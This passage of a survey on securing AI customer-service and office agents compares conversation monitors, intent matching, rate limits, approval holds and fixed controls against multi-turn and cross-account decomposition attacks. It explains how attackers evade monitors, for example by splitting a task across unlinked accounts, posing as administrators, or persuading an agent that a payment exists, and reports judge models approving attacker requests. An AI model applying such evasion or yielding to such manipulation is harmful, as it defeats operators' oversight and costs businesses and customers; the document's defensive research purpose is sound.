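Clustering helped at both traffic levels, but the detection rate was lower when attacks were rarer. A real service may have far more than 100 innocent conversations for each attack. At 100 to one, a stream with 272 attack conversations would contain 27,200 innocent ones, and the monitor would wrongly refuse at least one request in about 400 of them. The delay was small because about 99 percent of requests never reached the second language model.

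Six testers who could see the monitor's scores then attacked it for two months. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. The same happened with ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attempt under different user names. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after about 8,000 tokens.

### Matching by intent

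Clustering by meaning works less well if the parts of a plan have little in common on the surface. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to place questions that serve the same harmful goal close together, even if they concern different subjects. The system uses no account data. If a new request nearly repeats an earlier one, it applies the earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the apparent goal is close enough to that of any earlier request.

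TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76 percent of attacks whose goals were absent from the training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent per request. In a related test, the first block came by the third request on average.

The system has to store past requests, and an attacker can wait until it deletes them. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor held about six million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second. The system could merge similar entries and store only a quarter of the traffic volume with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell when it stored 15 percent or less.

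TwinGate doesn't take users' identities into account, so it can block an innocent user whose question fits with another user's earlier one. The low false-positive rate may understate this problem, because the innocent requests used to measure it came from general collections of questions, and most of them probably had little to do with the harmful goals.

### Two worlds with the same record

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case, in which innocent users request exactly the same pieces as the attacker. Two of the researchers had also worked on TwinGate.

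Suppose a harmful task requires three answers, and three accounts that the service can't connect each ask for a different one. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers elsewhere, or three strangers might each need one answer for ordinary work. The messages, accounts, times and order are identical in both cases.

Any rule that uses only this record must make the same decisions in both worlds, given the same random numbers for any random choices. If it releases all three answers, the attack succeeds in the first world, but if it blocks one, an innocent person loses an answer in the second. A better language model can't resolve this, because it calculates its scores and summaries from the same record.

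The service can still reduce attack success by blocking some innocent users too. Since the attack needs all three answers, the service only has to block the one that the fewest innocent users want. If 10 innocent users ask for A, 20 for B and 40 for C, refusing A to everyone stops the attack and blocks 10 innocent requests. Tossing a coin to decide whether to refuse A to everyone halves attack success and blocks five innocent requests on average. If the attacker and the innocent users all arrive through equally unfamiliar accounts, no rule can reduce attack success by the same amount while blocking fewer innocent requests.

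Lasting accounts reduce the number of innocent requests the service has to block. If all 10 innocent requests for A come from one account that the service can recognize, it can block only the first instead of all 10, and still block an attacker who arrives with a new account.

Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes for 91 tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. They assumed that the defender knows exactly which piece each request provides and that the attacker tries once. With lasting accounts, stopping every attack required blocking about 0.80 percent of the innocent requests, or one per task. With a new account for every innocent user's job, it required blocking 17.54 percent, or 1,998 requests.

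Real traffic probably lies between these extremes. When the researchers randomly assigned innocent requests to recurring groups, attacks still had a median success rate of 80 percent against a rule that blocked 1 percent of the innocent requests. Repeated attempts favor the attacker and eventually also remove the advantage that recognizable accounts give the defender.

### How existing monitors performed

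The 91 tasks are programming jobs with an unauthorized purpose, which the screening models refused when asked directly. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including no defence. An acceptable policy could block at most 1 percent of the matched innocent requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. The table below shows some results for a single attempt, along with those for a hypothetical defender who knows who combines the answers.

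| Policy | Attack success | Matched innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads a cumulative summary | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Exact record of every piece released, all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |
| Imaginary defender | 0% | 0% |

The judge with a summary did best among the policies that stayed within both limits. The clustering monitor and TwinGate stayed within them only because they blocked nothing. These two monitors were adapted versions running on unfamiliar tasks, so the results don't contradict the earlier tests, which used different attacks and allowed different error rates.

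Most of the monitors could recognize what a request was for, but not whether it came from the attacker or an innocent user. Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for a piece the attacker needed from unrelated requests with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. When the attacker and an innocent user requested the same piece, the AUCs for telling them apart were between 0.49 and 0.54, after the researchers removed an introduction that appeared only in the innocent requests.

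Sun and colleagues had to construct the innocent requests and decide how to spread them across accounts, because public data doesn't show who combines the answers. The test therefore can't measure how often real innocent users ask for the same pieces as an attacker.

### Why refunds leave more evidence than answers

The limit concerns answers, which a user can copy and combine anywhere. It probably applies less strictly to agents that act on real accounts, but this is an inference, since Sun and colleagues did not test such actions. A refund is tied to an order and a payment card, and a transfer has a payee. If three accounts obtain refunds to the same card, the shop's records connect them. Three strangers would normally have three cards, so their records would differ from those of one person using three accounts and one card.

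A thief could avoid this link by using 20 accounts, each with its own order and card, claiming one refund on each, and combining the money at a bank, where the shop can't see it. That takes much more preparation than opening 20 chats. The thief could also use unconnected accounts to find out what proof the agent accepts, since those questions involve no order or card.

In office work, the sessions of an attack may be linked without any record of the link. Azarafrooz describes an agent that reads a secret from a settings file in one session, summarizes it in a weekly digest in another, and sends it out as an attachment in a third. Unless the system records that the digest contains material from a protected file, the final email looks ordinary.

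### What stronger identity checks cost

An operator can also make it harder to use many accounts. Brown and colleagues point out that each new account takes an attacker effort to set up, especially if it requires a separate payment method or proof of identity, and that frequent switching may look unusual. Sun and colleagues suggest reputation, payment and privacy-preserving credentials, among other measures. Neither paper measured how much these checks would reduce attacks or how many honest users they would exclude.

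An identity check could exclude people without a bank card or identity document. Those who pass lose some privacy, because a reliable identity lets the operator link everything they ask across all their sessions. Detection relies on the same linking, so the operator can't remove the privacy loss entirely without losing the benefit of the check.

A shop could reduce both problems by checking identity only before risky actions. Anyone could use a new account to ask about refunds, but the account's first refund or email change would have to wait for a check. This would delay the honest refunds that come from new accounts, whether that is 8 in every 1,000 or 175. A shop can count these refunds in its own records before it introduces the rule.

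An attacker may control even a familiar account. They can open accounts months in advance, or take over a customer's account along with its good history. A check when the customer opens the account would not stop a later takeover.

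## What is gained by combining rate limits with conversation monitoring?

A thief who has taken over a familiar account can pass an identity check but still has to persuade the agent to act. A conversation monitor checks for that persuasion, and a rate limit counts the actions. Using both may stop attacks that one would miss, because a rate limit can catch a burst of refunds even when every request sounds ordinary, and a monitor can catch an elaborate story even when it leads to a single email change.

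In tests by Zhou and colleagues, safety models that read the full run readily flagged an older attack that makes a model reason at great length, but they missed nearly all the runaway tool calls. The limits capped the cost of those calls.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose a monitor detects 60 percent of attacks and flags 1 percent of innocent conversations, while an alarm on action counts detects 50 percent and flags 0.5 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of attacks, so an operator who acts on either alarm detects 80 percent and flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.995, or about 1.5 percent, of innocent conversations. An operator who acts only when both alarms go off detects 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of attacks and flags 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.005 percent of innocent conversations.

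The precision figures below assume that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack.

| The operator acts on | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor alone | 60% | 1% | 5.7% |
| The count alone | 50% | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| Either alarm | 80% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| Both alarms together | 30% | 0.005% | 86% |

Acting on an alarm from either the rate limit or the conversation monitor finds the most attacks, but about 19 in 20 flagged customers are innocent, so the response has to be mild. Alarms from both could justify suspending an account, but waiting for both would let 70 percent of attacks continue.

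If the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, the second one adds less. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula. For detectors that miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks,

missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they are independent. With ρ at 0.3, the pair in the example misses 27 percent of attacks and detects 73 percent. At 0.82, the maximum for these rates, the count also misses every attack that the monitor misses, so the pair detects only the 60 percent that the monitor detects alone. The correlation can also be negative. If the count caught every attack that the monitor missed, the pair would miss nothing.

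False alarms can be correlated too. A customer whose parcel arrived crushed may file several claims and write long, angry messages, which could set off both detectors. If ρ is also 0.3 for innocent conversations, the share of them that sets off both alarms rises from 0.005 to 0.22 percent. Precision for the stricter rule then falls from 86 to about 15 percent, which is no longer high enough to justify suspending anyone.

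### Do different layers miss different attacks?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured these correlations for checks on single agent actions. One layer searched the text of each action for 174 fixed patterns, and the others were language models that judged the same text. The test set included 560 actions that should have been blocked.

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
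|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The fixed patterns and the judge missed the same actions about as often as expected if their misses were independent, while the two judges missed the same actions almost five times as often as independence would predict. Using judges from different companies didn't remove this overlap. Another judge, based on a DeepSeek model, missed many of the same actions.

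Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud services to the fixed patterns, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting actions sent to a person as misses. The new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. An operator choosing a second detector should therefore measure how many of the first one's misses it catches.

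These results support pairing a model with a check that works differently, but Yang tested a pattern matcher rather than a rate limit, and did not test conversations or attackers who adapt. Yang detected no correlation between the two layers, but the data were not enough to establish that they were independent. On a set of risky commands from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, the pattern matcher's misses overlapped much more with the judges'.

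Alotaibi and Ahmed found that testing defences separately can also lead to underestimates of the harm to innocent users. They stacked seven defences against single-prompt jailbreaks. The separate results implied that the stack would refuse 60 percent of the harmless test prompts, but it refused 83 percent. The main model, Vicuna-7B, is old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the gap is a reason to test the combined system.

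### Tests against attacks over several turns

Direct evidence on combining a rate limit with a conversation monitor is scarce. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested two monitors together on five-turn conversations in which users ask an assistant to help them manipulate another person. One monitor reads the user's requests before the assistant replies, and the other checks the reply. Both keep a running sum that decays by 15 percent per turn.

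Without a defence, the assistants gave harmful help in 78.9 percent of the attacks, averaged over eight models. The first monitor lowered this to 13.0 percent, the second to 10.1 percent, and the two together to zero in 4,000 attacks. But most of each monitor's failures came from a single model. The first had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, and the second had none on Qwen2.5-14B. On the other seven models, the second monitor alone lowered the rate to 0.6 percent or less. The pair therefore did better mainly because each monitor worked on the model where the other failed. Those two failures may have had a technical cause.

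Both monitors use the same judge, and neither counts actions. In the main test, conversations from people seeking protection from manipulation also bypassed the monitors, so the result doesn't include the false alarms an operator would face.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room in which five agents run the plant and an attacker sends up to ten messages, adapting them to the responses. The attack succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function. Its two optional defenses are a stack of guardrails, including a rate limit for each sender, and a safety advisor, an additional model that reviews decisions but can't veto them. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, based on about 72 sessions per figure.

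| Agents' model and starting condition | No defence | Guardrails | Advisor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, normal operation | 26.4% | 20.8% | 18.1% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, accident | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, normal operation | 38.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, accident | 40.8% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The combination did far better than either defence alone in the first row, but not in the other three. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in normal operation, the success rate was higher with both defences than with neither. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but a result that appears in only one of four conditions is weak support for combining defences in general.

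The advisor ran on the same model as the other agents. Lee and colleagues found that the Claude Haiku 4.5 advisor approved many requests from attackers posing as someone in authority, while the GPT-5.4-mini advisor rejected the same requests. They also suspect that some guardrails failed because Claude Haiku 4.5 more often expressed harmful steps in ordinary prose, which the guardrails could not classify. A refund counter should avoid this problem because it acts on the tool call that issues the refund. The team turned the guardrails on as a group, so the rate limit's contribution can't be determined from the table.

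### The refund example under four set-ups

We can compare the designs on the same eight turns of the refund attack. The limit allows three refunds, and the CUSUM monitor raises its alarm at turn 6, as before.

| Set-up | Refunds paid | Email address changed? | Effect on an honest customer with the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | $150 | Yes | The fourth refund fails |
| Monitor, with alarms reviewed the next day | $200 | Yes | None during the conversation |
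| Monitor that pauses the agent | $150 | No | The conversation stops at turn 6 |
| Monitor that tightens the limits | $150 | No | The last refund and the email change wait for a person |

The limit alone blocks the refund at turn 7 but not the email change. If staff don't review the monitor's alarms until the next day, the monitor prevents nothing, although they might recover the account sooner. If an alarm pauses the agent, it blocks both the last refund and the email change, but a false alarm stops an honest customer from even asking where a parcel is.

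In the combined design, the alarm at turn 6 lowers the limit on unapproved refunds and email changes to zero. The agent can still answer questions and look up orders. When the customer asks for the fourth refund and the email change, the program holds each request for a member of staff.

The first advantage of the combined design is that a false alarm does less harm, so the operator can set a lower alarm level. At the example's level of 0.20, the design saves no more money than pausing the agent does. If the level were 0.10, the running sum would reach it at turn 4, the third refund would wait for approval, and the shop would lose 100 dollars instead of 150. More of the honest customers would also have to wait.

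The other advantage is that the original limit still applies if the monitor raises no alarm. If every turn scored 0.04 lower, there would be no alarm, and a shop that relied on the monitor alone would pay all four refunds. The combined design would still stop after three. The email change would go through in both cases.

### Holding an action

Holding actions can also reduce the number of conversations staff must review. In a million conversations with 1,000 attacks, the monitor with a 60 percent detection rate flags 600 attacks and 9,990 innocent conversations. If staff review all of them, 5.7 percent of the reviews concern an attack. If they review only those in which the customer then requests a refund or an email change, and every attacker but only one in five innocent customers does so, they review about 2,600 conversations, of which 23 percent are attacks. This does not help with attacks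 that finish before the alarm, because no action remains to hold.

Approval steps are already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found them in 15 production systems. Some let an administrator choose whether to allow an action, warn about it, require a further check or deny it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that searches agent-written code for sensitive tools and waits for approval before running it. In the refund example, approval must come from the shop's staff, not the customer.

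Which actions to hold depends partly on whether the operator can undo them. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an engineer lists every action that changes a record and marks whether it is reversible. A separate program then allows, holds, escalates or denies each important call.

| State of the conversation | Order lookup | Refund | Email change |
|---|---|---|---|
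| No alarm | Allowed | Allowed up to the limit | Allowed once |
| Mild suspicion | Allowed | Requires a photo of the damage | Held |
| Alarm | Allowed | Held | Held |
| Staff confirm an attack | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

OWASP describes a wider range of responses. When confidence is low or little is at stake, an operator may just log the event. Stronger responses include watching the user more closely, slowing the session, disabling particular tools, suspending the account and shutting the system down. The shop should attach any hold to the customer's account, so that it also applies in a new chat.

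A hold protects the shop only if the reviewer makes the right decision. One of the judges in Yang's test sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if all of those count as caught and 9.8 percent if none do. The paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, so an operator shouldn't assume that every held attack fails.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder kind of hold against prompt injection. The system blocks calls that break an explicit rule, such as an email to someone the user didn't name. It also counts text tokens, tool calls, and actions that change data or involve a third party. If a count exceeds the 95th percentile for similar innocent tasks, the system holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 38.7 to 16.5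 percent, and the agents completed at least as many of the users' tasks as before.

That response would suit the refund example less well. Du and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so reminding the agent of the user's request can bring it back to the task. But an agent that already believes the customer's story may repeat the refund. The system also multiplies the threshold by 1.5 after each intervention to avoid repeatedly interrupting long tasks. If the shop did this with a limit of three refunds, the limit would exceed ten after three interventions, so a customer who kept asking could get more refunds before the next intervention.

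### The case for relying on fixed controls

Some security researchers argue that defenders should not rely much on detection, because an attacker who can persuade the agent can probably also persuade or avoid a model that monitors it. They want permissions, checks in the payment system and approval for dangerous actions to prevent the harm even if every model is fooled.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* bases this argument on six months of tests by its own attack team. The most common defence the team met was an instruction to avoid risky behavior, sometimes backed by a second model as judge. NVIDIA says three general techniques "reliably defeat" such defences. One is social engineering, where the testers often only had to claim that they were administrators or were debugging the agent. Judges also tend to approve ordinary programming commands, such as installing a package,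 even when an attacker controls what those commands run. NVIDIA therefore recommends fixed controls as the first line of defence. It gives no success rates for the attacks or the judges.

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a post for the security company Akamai, makes the same argument with a fictional AI travel agent. An attacker convinces the agent that a flight has already been paid for. A booking tool that accepts the agent's claim issues the ticket, but one that checks the payment records finds no transaction and refuses, however convincing the conversation was. Amit also recommends monitoring the agent, but not as the final authority on whether a payment exists.

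An article by a Sophos employee in SC Media advises companies to assume that attackers will compromise the model and to limit what those attackers can do afterwards. It cites a test of 12 defences against prompt injection in which human attackers had a bypass rate of 100 percent. The Instagram takeovers also fit this view, because a working check on the email address would have prevented them without any monitor.

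Fixed rules can also take earlier actions into account. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a policy that blocks unauthorized network communication after an agent has read sensitive local data, even if it permits each step on its own. The shop could hold any email change in a session that has already had three refunds. In the refund example, that rule and the refund limit together would work as well as the combined design, without a monitor.

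### What fixed controls can't decide

An action can be permitted and valid and still result from manipulation. The shop's payment system can check that an order exists, that it contains the item and that nobody has already received a refund for it. It would reject the refund for the lost day because that refund isn't tied to any item. But it can't verify that a scratch is real, so a thief could claim a fourth damaged item instead of a lost day.

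The SC Media article acknowledges a similar limit. A sandbox, which restricts the files and networks an agent can reach, doesn't prevent misuse of the tools it needs for its work. NVIDIA's testers often found agents with more access than they needed. Removing that access would stop many attacks with little downside, but a refund agent must still be able to issue refunds.

A rule about sequences also works only for sequences the operator has thought of. A thief who knew that email changes wait after three refunds could stop after two. The shop could hold email changes after the first refund, but then every honest customer with a refund and a new email address would wait. Requiring approval for all refunds and email changes would close the gap without relying on detection, but it would delay everyone and give staff far more work.

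A monitor can help the shop decide which valid requests deserve extra scrutiny. This is much easier than guaranteeing that no attack succeeds, and a monitor that misses 40 percent of attacks can still be useful if the limits bound the damage from the attacks it misses. An attacker who fools the monitor avoids the extra scrutiny but still faces the shop's fixed checks. The monitor must therefore be able to tighten the limits but not loosen them. Otherwise, an attacker could get more refunds by obtaining a reassuring score.

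NVIDIA's tests suggest that fixed controls can make conversation monitoring more useful. When network restrictions prevented the testers from connecting directly to an agent's machine, they had to work through the chat, keeping the agent on course, getting around output filters and restarting sessions after refusals. This slowed them down and made success less reliable. These steps also leave messages and refusals for a monitor to read.
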